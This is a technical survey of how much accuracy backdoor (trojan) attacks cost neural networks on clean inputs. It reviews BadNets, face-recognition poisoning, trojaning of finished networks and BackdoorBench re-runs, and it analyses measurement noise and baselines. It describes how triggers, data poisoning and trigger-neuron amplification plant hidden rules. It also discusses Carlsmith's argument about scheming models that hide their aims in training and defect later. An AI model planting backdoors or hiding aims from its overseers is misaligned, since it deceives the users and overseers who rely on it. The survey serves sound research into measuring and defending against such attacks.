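# The Clean-Task Accuracy Cost of Inserting Backdoors into Neural Networks

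## What a backdoor is and how its cost on clean inputs is measured

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that changes the network's output whenever the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On a clean input, one without the trigger, the network should behave as if the rule were absent. Attackers can plant backdoors in image classifiers, language models and agents that learn by trial and error. The person who receives the model has little reason to suspect a backdoor, because ordinary tests contain no triggers.

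The best-known example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a network to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled these pictures as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On signs without a sticker, the network did about as well as one trained without the altered pictures.

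We might expect a backdoor to reduce a network's accuracy on clean inputs, because the network has a fixed number of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and some of them are now also used for the backdoor. If accuracy hardly falls, a natural explanation is that the network has spare capacity, meaning it can fit a further rule without getting worse at its main task. Learning theorists have a formal counterpart called memorization capacity. But before arguing for any explanation, we need a reliable measurement of the accuracy loss, which is harder to get than it looks when the loss is small.

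The size of the accuracy loss also matters to the study of AI risk. Some writers worry about models that hide their real aims during training, and one reason to worry less is that a hidden aim might lower performance, so that training would gradually remove it. Carlsmith (2023) sets out a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs*, a report on models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model has to work out that good behaviour serves its aims and check whether it is time to defect, and this extra reasoning may lower its score. His toy estimate supposes a network with up to 10,000 serial steps per input that uses ten of them to decide to play along, or about 0.1% of its computation. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any benefit from having a simpler goal, but grants that differences this small could easily disappear in the noise of training. Backdoors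 let researchers measure one part of the argument, which is how much accuracy a model loses by carrying a conditional rule that ordinary inputs never set off. They provide much less evidence about the effect of the extra reasoning, because a backdoor responds to a trigger and needs no plan.

### What the attacker controls

The American standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Of these capabilities, access to training matters most for how much a backdoor lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 20 attacks, divides attackers into those who can only manipulate the training data and those who also control the training process.

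A data-only attacker alters or adds a fraction of the training examples, called the poisoning rate. Sometimes the altered examples keep their correct labels, which is called clean-label poisoning. The victim then trains the network using their own training recipe, so any loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends partly on that recipe. The attacker cannot check the finished network's accuracy and try again.

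Someone who runs the training has far more room. This might be a company to which the user has outsourced the work, or a stranger who uploads a ready-made model. Such an attacker can write good behaviour on clean inputs directly into the quantity that training minimises. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, an earlier platform for comparing attacks, express the attacker's objective as the average over the training set of

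ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t) + λ ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f is the network, x an input, y its correct label, r the trigger, x ⊕ r the input with the trigger added, and t the output that the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is large when the output is far from the desired one. The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about clean inputs compared with triggered ones. An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues allow this in their threat model, and forbid only changes to the network's architecture, because the user has specified it.

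The division is less clear in practice. Wu and colleagues classify the BadNets attack as data poisoning, and it does work by poisoning the training data. But in some of the BadNets experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker with access only to the data could not have done.

### The measures

For a classifier f and n clean test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, the basic measure is

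clean accuracy = (number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

The attacker's own measure uses m test inputs to which the experimenter has added the trigger:

attack success rate = (number of j for which f(xⱼ ⊕ r) = t) / m

The target class t is the same for every input in an all-to-one backdoor, but depends on the true class in an all-to-all backdoor, which maps each class to a different wrong one. Triggered test inputs that already belong to the target class inflate the attack success rate. With ten equally common classes, a network with no backdoor would score about 10% on a test set that includes them.

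The cost of the backdoor is then

clean-accuracy drop = clean accuracy of the baseline model − clean accuracy of the backdoored model

in percentage points, where the baseline model is one trained in the same way without the backdoor. A negative drop means that the backdoored model scored higher. Points can make a loss look smaller than it feels to the user: a fall from 93.65% to 92.65% is one point, but the number of errors goes up by nearly a sixth.

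A drop in clean accuracy also means little without the attack success rate. A network that ignores the trigger completely has a drop of zero, but its backdoor doesn't work. Pang and colleagues consider even the two numbers together insufficient, because an attacker can trade one against the other, and a single pair of figures doesn't show how much of one is lost to improve the other.

Language models produce text, so researchers often measure how well they predict it. If a test text has T tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to each token after seeing the ones before,

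perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better. If a backdoor raises the average loss per token by 0.01, perplexity rises by about 1%, for example from 10.0 to 10.1. Perplexity can only be compared between models that split text into tokens in the same way. When a language model answers questions that have right or wrong answers, accuracy can be used as it is for images.

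For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewards for what it does, the measure is the return, the sum of the rewards in one episode:

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

For reinforcement learning agents, researchers average the return, or total reward per episode, over many episodes without the trigger and compare it with the baseline agent's average. *SleeperNets* (2024), a paper on attacks against such agents, reports the result as a percentage of the return of an agent trained without poisoning. These percentages can mislead because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. If an agent collects 95 and the baseline collects 100, the agent reaches 95% of the baseline. If 900 were added to every episode's total reward, the same agent would reach 99.5% with no change in either agent's behavior.

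### A fair baseline

Each of these measurements is a difference between a backdoored model and a baseline without the backdoor, so it is only as reliable as the baseline. A fair baseline has the same architecture, training data (apart from the poison), training schedule and number of passes over the data as the backdoored model. Both sides of the comparison should also consist of several networks trained from different random starting points.

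Using a baseline from another paper can make the measured accuracy loss badly misleading. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Wu and colleagues report 93.65% clean accuracy on it for an ordinary PreAct-ResNet18 network trained without extra tricks. Pang and colleagues report 95.37% for the closely related ResNet18. Neither network has a backdoor, so the 1.7-point gap comes entirely from details of the network and its training. Comparing a backdoored model from one laboratory with a clean model from the other could therefore make the backdoor appear to lower or raise accuracy by 1.7 points.

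Even within one laboratory, a baseline trained on "the same data" can be defined in more than one way. If the attacker relabels a tenth of the training pictures, the backdoored network has a tenth fewer good examples of its main task to learn from, so part of any drop in accuracy comes from the missing data rather than the backdoor. A second baseline, trained only on the remaining nine tenths, would separate the two effects. If the attacker instead trains a finished model further on poisoned examples, the baseline should get the same amount of further training on clean ones, since extra training can itself change accuracy.

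### How small a drop a test can detect

Suppose the baseline is fair. The 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 are still only a sample of the pictures that a network might meet, and another 10,000 would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the size of this wobble, the standard error. With right-or-wrong answers, accuracy p and n independent questions, it is

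SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9365 × 0.0635 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0024

or 0.24 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a measured 93.65% means something between about 93.2% and 94.1%.

If a backdoored network of similar accuracy is tested on another 10,000 pictures, both scores have sampling error, and the standard error of their difference is √(0.24² + 0.24²), or about 0.34 points. The scores must therefore differ by about 0.7 points (1.96 × 0.34) for this one comparison to show a difference in accuracy at the 95% level.

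If a backdoor truly lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points, the measured drop will reach the 0.7-point threshold only about half the time, since it is as likely to fall below the true drop as above it. A drop has to be about one point to be detected four times out of five. Detecting a 0.3-point drop that reliably would take roughly 100,000 test images for each network, ten times as many as CIFAR-10's test set contains.

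Testing both networks on the same pictures helps a good deal. Some pictures are hard for almost any network, so part of the wobble is common to both scores and cancels when one subtracts them. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

where A and B are the two models and ρ is the correlation between their scores, picture by picture. With a correlation of 0.5 the bar comes down from 0.7 points to about 0.5. The catch is that the calculation needs the result for each picture, and a published table of accuracies does not contain those. For language models there is a further gain to be had from averaging over repeated answers to the same question; according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments can then detect differences several times smaller.

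Questions in language tests often come in groups, such as several about one passage. Answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so the test provides less information than it would if the same number of questions were independent. When Miller allowed for this grouping on a reading test called DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Accuracy also varies with the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 500 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy averaged 90.70% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and he concluded that the seed alone could explain a half-point gap between two networks. In a shorter training setup, he tested 10,000 seeds, and the best scored 1.82 points higher than the worst.

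Picard took this to mean that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reached a different conclusion from 60,000 runs at each training length. His longest runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between best and worst. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so their advantage came almost entirely from the particular images in the first half. Jordan's evidence is stronger, at least for networks trained to convergence. He did find real differences in quality between seeds in short runs and when fine-tuning a large BERT-family language model, so seeds may also matter when an attacker adds a backdoor through a brief round of extra training.

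Comparing one clean network with one backdoored network is weak evidence of a small drop in clean accuracy. With Jordan's spread of 0.15 points, two networks that differ only in their seed will be up to about 0.4 points apart in 95% of cases. Averaging five runs of each kind reduces this to roughly 0.2, but many published papers don't average. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as fixing one seed and reporting the result.

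The common statement that an attack causes "no significant drop" must therefore be read in light of the test's precision. Suppose a single unpaired comparison on CIFAR-10 gives a drop of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of about 0.4 to a loss of about 1.0. The backdoor may have no effect on clean accuracy, or it may lower it by a full point, and the test is too imprecise to distinguish the two. Such imprecise tests are common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites earlier work showing that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the effects claimed in papers.

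To show that a drop in accuracy is negligible, researchers have to state beforehand the largest drop they would call negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ when the model hasn't changed. The obvious counterpart for backdoors is to compare two clean models trained with different seeds. The same paper cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so reported error bars may be too narrow.

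### Why published costs may look too small

Noise can raise or lower the measured drop in clean accuracy, but selection mostly lowers it, because the people who measure the drop are usually the people who designed the backdoor, and they count a small drop as part of success. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the user accepts a network only if it reaches a target accuracy on the user's held-out data. A backdoor that lowers accuracy too much has therefore failed by definition, and its designers will keep adjusting it or abandon it. Independent comparisons are not entirely free of this selection. When Pang and colleagues studied how trigger size affects attacks, they limited the amount of optimisation so that every attack's clean-accuracy drop stayed below 3%. That is a sensible way to compare success rates, but it means they partly chose the drop themselves.

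Picard suspects that researchers who keep tweaking a model are unknowingly searching for a lucky random seed. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Researchers who train a backdoored network a few times and keep the best run, but train the baseline only once, can hide a real drop in clean accuracy of that size.

Average accuracy can also hide a larger loss in a single class. Gu and colleagues tested several triggers on traffic signs, including a sticker with a small picture of a bomb, in an attack meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. With the bomb backdoor, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Such a loss is visible in a confusion matrix, a table showing which classes a network mistakes for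 which, and Wu and colleagues include one among their analysis tools.

Accuracy on a single class is noisier than accuracy across all classes because it is measured on fewer pictures. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class. At 93.65% accuracy, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison can distinguish from noise rises from 0.7 points across all classes to about 2.1 points within one class.

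## Clean accuracy in the papers that introduced image-classifier attacks

The early papers on backdoors in image classifiers all reported little loss of clean accuracy, but they assumed very different attackers. Gu and colleagues gave the attacker control of the whole training run. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker can only add a few training images and knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the attacker downloads a trained network and retrains part of it without the original data.

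### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network, a standard one with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, had a clean accuracy of 99.5% without a backdoor. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every clean image, so a clean digit could not set off the backdoor.

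The poisoned examples were extra copies of training digits, with the trigger added and a false label. The originals stayed in the training set, so the network lost no clean examples. Any drop in clean accuracy would therefore have to come from the backdoor itself or from changes to the training settings.

In the all-to-all version, the trigger was meant to make the network label each digit as the next one up. The backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of digits with the trigger. Its clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the original network. Before rounding, the difference is 0.03 points, or about three of the 10,000 digits in MNIST's standard test set. Changes in clean error within single classes were just as small. The error on fours rose from 0.20% to 0.40% and the error on sevens fell from 0.58% to 0.39%, a change of about two images in each class. At this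 level of accuracy, two networks' error rates must differ by about 0.2 points for one unpaired comparison to distinguish them.

The researchers also tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The clean error was at most 0.17 percentage points above the baseline's and in some cases 0.05 points below it. Even the largest increase is within the noise, though if real it would mean a third more errors. The range leans towards a loss, but all 90 comparisons share one baseline network, and if that network happened to do well, every backdoored network would look worse by comparison.

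The first layer of the backdoored networks contained filters that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, yet the networks showed no measurable loss of accuracy on clean digits. Error on clean digits rose, however, as the share of poisoned training images grew.

### Road signs

For the American road signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster-RCNN, a much larger network that finds the signs in a photograph and then classifies them. The dataset had 8,612 pictures and three classes. The triggers were a yellow square, an image of a bomb and an image of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Each trigger made the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

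The paper's introduction reports a drop in clean accuracy of less than 1% for backdoors of this kind. That is true of the yellow square, which lowered average clean accuracy from 90.0% to 89.3%, and of the flower, which raised it to 90.2%. But the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points. The drop was also larger for a different backdoor, in which the yellow square makes the network assign every sign to a random wrong class. That backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points to 86.4%, which the paper describes as only marginally lower.

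The bomb's large loss on speed-limit signs was part of a wider pattern:

| Clean accuracy (%) | Baseline | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Reported average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

With all three triggers, accuracy fell on speed-limit signs, by 3.6 to 12.0 points, and rose on warning signs. The reported averages are consistent with a test set in which nearly half the signs are warning signs and less than a quarter are speed-limit signs, so the gains on warning signs offset the losses on speed-limit signs. If each class counted equally, average accuracy would fall by 1.7 points with the yellow square, 4.3 with the bomb, and 0.4 with the flower, for which the reported average rose by 0.2.

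Speed limit is the class the backdoor assigns to stop signs. The poisoned stop signs may have made that class harder to learn, because its training pictures no longer all looked alike. But the three backdoored networks are again compared with a single baseline, and the same pattern would appear if that baseline were unusually good at speed-limit signs.

These figures appear to contain at least one misprint. The paper gives the baseline's accuracy on clean stop signs as 89.7% in one place and 87.8% in another, while the figures for the other two classes and the average are the same in both. The 89.7% figure fits the average better. The 1.9-point discrepancy is larger than most of the accuracy drops discussed here.

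### From American to Swedish signs

People often adapt a trained network to a new task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the backdoored network for American signs, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains its three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs in five classes. As a baseline, they did the same with the American-sign network that had no backdoor.

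The network retrained from a backdoored one scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for the baseline. Some of the backdoor survived the retraining. With the trigger present, the network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the baseline.

The overall gain was 2.2 points, but accuracy on individual classes changed by much more. Accuracy on mandatory signs rose from 55.3% to 69.0%, while accuracy on warning signs fell from 68.1% to 63.5%. Changes this large in both directions suggest that the retrained networks vary a lot from one run to the next, and the comparison has only one network on each side.

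The researchers then strengthened the backdoor by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger, and this time clean accuracy clearly fell. As they raised the amplification factor from 1 to 100, clean accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 59.4%, while accuracy on signs with the trigger dropped from 61.6% to 30.8%. They describe a factor of 20 as a good trade-off that lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but their figures show a clean accuracy of 68.3% at that setting, which is 4.4 points below the Swedish baseline and 6.6 points below the same network before amplification.

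### Faces and a handful of poisoned pictures

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network, from scratch and tested it on ten pictures of each person, 12,830 in all. The baseline's clean accuracy was 97.83%. With a test set of this size, a single unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 0.36 percentage points.

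The smallest attack added five slightly altered copies of one person's photograph to the training data under another person's name. In ten repetitions, the backdoor worked on every test, and clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%. Five pictures in 600,000 can hardly affect accuracy on everyone else, so these results roughly measure how much DeepID's accuracy normally varies between runs. The midpoint of the range is about 97.68%, but the paper's baseline is 97.83%, so drops measured from it may be about 0.15 points too large.

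The baseline figure is also somewhat too high as an estimate of accuracy on new pictures, because Chen and colleagues trained for 450 passes over the data and kept the version that did best on the test set. If they chose the poisoned networks in the same way, the bias largely cancels when the two are compared.

A second kind of backdoor used a whole image as its trigger, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random coloured dots, which the researchers blended faintly into the training faces. They report results for 16 combinations of image, faintness and number of poisoned pictures. In 15 of these, clean accuracy was below the 97.83% baseline, and in six the drop was larger than the sampling noise. With a baseline of 97.68%, only ten are below. These losses are concentrated where the trigger was faintest or the poisoned pictures most numerous.

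The largest drop in clean accuracy was 2.24 points, or about 290 test pictures. It occurred with 1,154 poisoned pictures, roughly 0.2% of the data, with the cartoon blended in at only 2% strength. At that strength, the poisoned pictures are almost ordinary faces of many different people, all labelled as one person, so the poison probably acted partly as plain mislabelling. The paper nevertheless states in summary that the blended attacks did not decrease clean accuracy. That is fair for its best case, in which 115 pictures with the random dots gave a success rate of 97.4% and a drop of 0.01 points.

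With glasses, the third kind of trigger, clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%. About 57 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate of around 90% with medium-sized glasses. Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a 38-layer network, by poisoning only the data for its last layer. They state that clean accuracy was never affected, but the only clean accuracy they give for this network is the baseline's 99.56%.

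In this experiment, average accuracy is especially uninformative about the person whose name the attacker uses. Each pass over the data drew 90 pictures per name. A name had about 470 genuine pictures on average, so after adding 1,154 poisoned ones, more than two thirds of the pictures under the target's name would be poisoned. The test set contains only ten clean pictures of that person, so average accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points even if the network misclassified all ten.

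### Backdoors added to finished networks

Liu and colleagues started from the hardest position for keeping clean accuracy, because their attacker has no training data. The attacker reconstructs substitute inputs from the network and retrains some of the network's layers on them, with and without the trigger. The researchers tested the attack on five networks, which recognise faces, spoken numbers and ages, judge whether a sentence is positive, and steer a simulated car.

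The paper's text describes the accuracy column in its main table as the original network's, but its list of definitions and later results show that the figures belong to the backdoored networks. Adding the drops back gives baselines of 78.0% for faces (a drop of 2.6 points), 99.0% for speech (3.0), 55.8% for age (0.2) and 79.0% for sentences (3.5). The driving network's steering error on the normal road stayed at 0.018, and rose to 0.393 when the trigger, a roadside billboard, was in view.

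These drops are larger than most of those in the two 2017 papers, but the backdoor may not account for all of the lost accuracy. Retraining on artificial inputs can reduce a network's accuracy even without a trigger. When Liu and colleagues smoothed the reconstructed faces to look more natural, clean accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.4%, so the quality of the substitute data matters. They compared the backdoored network with the untouched original, not with a copy retrained on the same artificial inputs without the trigger.

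For faces, they also measured clean accuracy on the pictures used to train the original network. A network does better on pictures it was trained on, and retraining can erode that advantage. They also used a separate set of unfamiliar faces to test whether the network produces similar internal features for two pictures of the same person. In most settings, there was no loss on this test, so the 2.6-point drop may overstate what a user would notice with new faces.

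The drop in clean accuracy also varied greatly with the settings. Across the paper's face-recognition variants, it ranged from nothing to 22.8 points and was typically about six. A trigger covering 10% of the picture caused no drop and always worked, while one covering 4% produced the 22.8-point drop. In speech recognition, using a short burst of noise as the trigger lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, and using one three times as long lowered it by 1.5. Smaller triggers are harder for people to notice, but in these experiments they were also harder to insert without lowering clean accuracy.

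### The first reported drops side by side

The table gives drops in accuracy in percentage points, with a minus sign where the backdoored network scored higher. The last column compares each drop with the sampling noise of a single unpaired test. Where a paper gives no test-set size, the column shows roughly how many test examples it would take to distinguish the drop from noise. The column does not account for variation between training runs.

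| Study | Task and backdoor | Network | Baseline (%) | Backdoored (%) | Drop | Attack success (%) | Larger than test noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Digits, all-to-all | 4-layer | 99.50 | 99.52 | −0.03 | 99.4 | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Digits, worst of 90 pairs | 4-layer | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.17 | over 99.9 | No |
| Gu and colleagues | US signs, yellow square | Faster-RCNN | 90.0 | 89.3 | 0.7 | 90.3 | Needs 14,500 |
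| Gu and colleagues | US signs, bomb | Faster-RCNN | 90.0 | 87.1 | 2.9 | 94.2 | Needs 900 |
| Gu and colleagues | US signs, flower | Faster-RCNN | 90.0 | 90.2 | −0.2 | 93.7 | Needs 170,000 |
| Gu and colleagues | US signs, random wrong class | Faster-RCNN | 90.0 | 86.4 | 3.6 | over 98 | Needs 600 |
| Gu and colleagues | Swedish signs after transfer | Faster-RCNN | 72.7 | 74.9 | −2.2 | No target class | Needs 3,100 |
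| Chen and colleagues | Faces, 5 copies of one photograph | DeepID | 97.83 | 97.50 to 97.85 | −0.02 to 0.33 | 100 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Faces, 115 with random dots | DeepID | 97.83 | 97.82 | 0.01 | 97.4 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Faces, 1,154 with faint cartoon | DeepID | 97.83 | 95.59 | 2.24 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Faces, glasses | DeepID | 97.83 | 97.50 to 98.00 | −0.17 to 0.33 | Varies with number and size | No |
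| Liu and colleagues | Faces | 38-layer | 78.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 | 95.5 | Needs 2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Spoken numbers | 19-layer | 99.0 | 96.0 | 3.0 | 100 | Needs 200 |
| Liu and colleagues | Age | 19-layer | 55.8 | 55.6 | 0.2 | 100 | Needs 470,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences | 3-layer | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 90.8 | Needs 1,100 |

Only the 2.24-point drop for the faint cartoon certainly exceeds test noise. The bomb and random-class drops on American signs very likely exceed it too, since a test set of one fifth of that dataset would have about 1,700 pictures. None of the improvements clearly exceeds noise.

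Apart from the ten runs with five poisoned photographs, each setting's figure appears to come from a single training run, so the random seed could account for many of the smaller drops.

The tasks were also fairly easy or had few classes. A network that already gets 99.5% of digits right may have ample capacity to learn another rule, so its result is weak evidence about a network that struggles with its main task. Of the five networks that Liu and colleagues attacked, the sentence network was by far the smallest and had the largest headline drop in accuracy. But the steering network, the next smallest, showed no change, and the face network, the largest, lost more accuracy than the age network. The tasks and triggers differed too, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

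The researchers chose the triggers, the amount of poison and the training settings. Gu and colleagues adjusted the training of some digit networks to make the attack work, and Chen and colleagues aimed to keep clean accuracy above 95%. Liu and colleagues reported a loss of 2.6 points for faces in their main table, although another of their settings had no loss. The 2.6-point loss was still less than half the typical loss across their settings.

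### Why a backdoored network can beat its baseline

Chance alone can explain the smallest gains, such as the three extra digits classified correctly on MNIST. If a backdoor has no effect on clean accuracy, the backdoored network should be more accurate than the clean one in about half of all comparisons.

The poisoned pictures can also provide a real benefit because they are additional training examples. In the all-to-all digit attack, the network has to recognise a seven with the trigger as a seven before it can label it an eight, so the false labels still train it to tell digits apart. The extra copies also add training steps to each pass over the data. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test would need a baseline trained with the same number of extra copies, correctly labelled and without the trigger.

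Training on the test data can also raise a backdoored network's accuracy. To show this, Liu and colleagues deliberately added the public dataset on which they would later measure accuracy to the retraining data. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 63.7% for the age network, from 78.0% to 79.6% for the face network, and by 2.7 points for VGG16, a widely used network for classifying everyday objects. Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to overfitting, meaning that the networks had learned those particular examples and were not necessarily better on new ones. The backdoor became less reliable, with its success rate on faces falling to 67.2%. Still, a user who compared the original and backdoored networks on the public dataset alone would choose the backdoored one.

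## Re-runs of many attacks under one protocol

The accuracy losses in the original attack papers are hard to compare because each group used different data, networks and training settings. BackdoorBench removes most of those differences by running many attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions. In the main set of experiments in the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues test 12 of its 20 attacks at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, on four datasets and four networks.

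Clean accuracy is a side result in that edition. None of the paper's ten listed analyses, on matters such as the choice of poisoned pictures and the speed of learning, uses it as a measure. The 2022 edition, which covers eight attacks, is more useful here. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the clean accuracy for each attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, so we can calculate the drops.

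### Baselines that move between editions

Both editions trained a PreAct-ResNet18 without a backdoor on each of four datasets. These include CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), GTSRB (German road signs in 43 classes), and Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects in 200 classes).

| Baseline clean accuracy (%) | 2022 edition | 2024 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.90 | 93.65 | −0.25 |
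| CIFAR-100 | 70.51 | 70.97 | +0.46 |
| GTSRB | 98.46 | 98.11 | −0.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.28 | 57.81 | +0.53 |

Baseline accuracy varied by up to half a percentage point, even though the same group trained the same kind of network on the same data. Many of the accuracy drops reported below are smaller than that.

To keep the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues used only basic training, without extras such as augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures). This also keeps baseline accuracy low. EfficientNet-B3, one of the five networks in the 2022 edition, reaches only 64.69% on CIFAR-10. Someone who wanted a good classifier would train it differently, and a backdoor might then reduce its accuracy by more or less than it does here.

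### Eight attacks at five poisoning rates

In six of the eight attacks, the attacker changes only the training data. BadNets puts a white 3 × 3 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. Blended mixes Hello Kitty into the whole picture at 20% strength. LF (low frequency) adds a smooth pattern, and SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) hides a slightly different pattern in each picture. LC (label consistent) and SIG, which adds wave-like stripes, are clean-label attacks. In the other two, Input-aware and WaNet, the attacker also controls training. Input-aware trains a second network to produce a new trigger for each picture, and WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the picture.

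The table gives the drop in clean accuracy from the 93.90% baseline, in percentage points, for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate, in per cent, is in brackets.

| Attack | 0.1% poison | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.29 (1) | 0.14 (50) | 0.76 (75) | 1.26 (89) | 2.58 (95) |
| Blended | 0.10 (56) | 0.22 (93) | 0.14 (95) | 0.23 (100) | 0.43 (100) |
| LF | 0.35 (13) | 0.05 (75) | 0.34 (86) | 0.55 (98) | 0.71 (99) |
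| SSBA | 0.01 (2) | 0.49 (36) | 0.47 (73) | 0.63 (95) | 1.02 (98) |
| LC | 0.08 (5) | 0.24 (19) | 0.12 (91) | 0.61 (100) | 9.31 (100) |
| SIG | 0.17 (41) | 0.10 (82) | 0.08 (83) | 0.26 (97) | 9.42 (98) |
| Input-aware | 1.96 (47) | 3.24 (56) | 2.16 (79) | 2.38 (90) | 3.23 (98) |
| WaNet | 1.72 (1) | 2.63 (1) | 3.25 (13) | 2.14 (86) | 2.65 (90) |

At poisoning rates up to 5%, five of the six data-only attacks lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.7 points, the smallest drop that stands out from test noise, and many of their backdoors work well. Blended at 1%, for example, succeeds on 95% of triggered pictures and lowers accuracy by 0.14 points. The exception is BadNets, which lowers accuracy by more than a point at 5% and by two and a half points at 10%. SSBA's drop also reaches one point at 10%. The two clean-label attacks lower accuracy by more than nine points at 10%, because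 at that rate they alter every training picture of the target class.

All forty drops are positive, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they are all measured from one baseline network, trained with one random seed, and its accuracy was probably a little high by chance. At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker alters only 50 of the 50,000 training pictures, too few to change clean accuracy much, so the six data-only networks in that column can serve almost as extra baselines. They average 93.73%, 0.17 points below the official baseline. Against the 2024 edition's baseline of 93.65%, 13 of the forty networks would show a gain.

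Wu and colleagues repeated some of their runs with five seeds but plotted only the attack success rate, so each drop in clean accuracy comes from a single run.

### Drops that the backdoor may not have caused

Input-aware and WaNet appear to reduce clean accuracy the most at low poisoning rates, by 1.7 to 3.3 points. But at rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, WaNet succeeds on only about 1% of triggered pictures, so it has no working backdoor, even though its clean accuracy is still 1.7 and 2.6 points below the baseline.

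The likely cause is the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of training steps over time. For the baseline and the data-only attacks, the step size shrinks steadily over 100 passes through the data. For the Input-aware and WaNet classifiers, the published settings put the first reduction at pass 100, when training is already over. If the researchers used those settings as listed, the step size never fell and these two kinds of network never converged.

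The benchmark's tests of defences support this explanation. One defence trains the finished network further on clean pictures equal to 5% of the training data. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the Input-aware network at a 5% poisoning rate, clean accuracy rose from 91.52% to 93.12%, while the attack success rate fell only from 90.2% to 89.3%. The extra training recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy without removing the backdoor. It lowered the clean accuracy of all six data-only networks at that rate, so it does not improve networks in general. A fair baseline for Input-aware and WaNet would have used their own training schedule, and most of their apparent loss of accuracy might then have disappeared.

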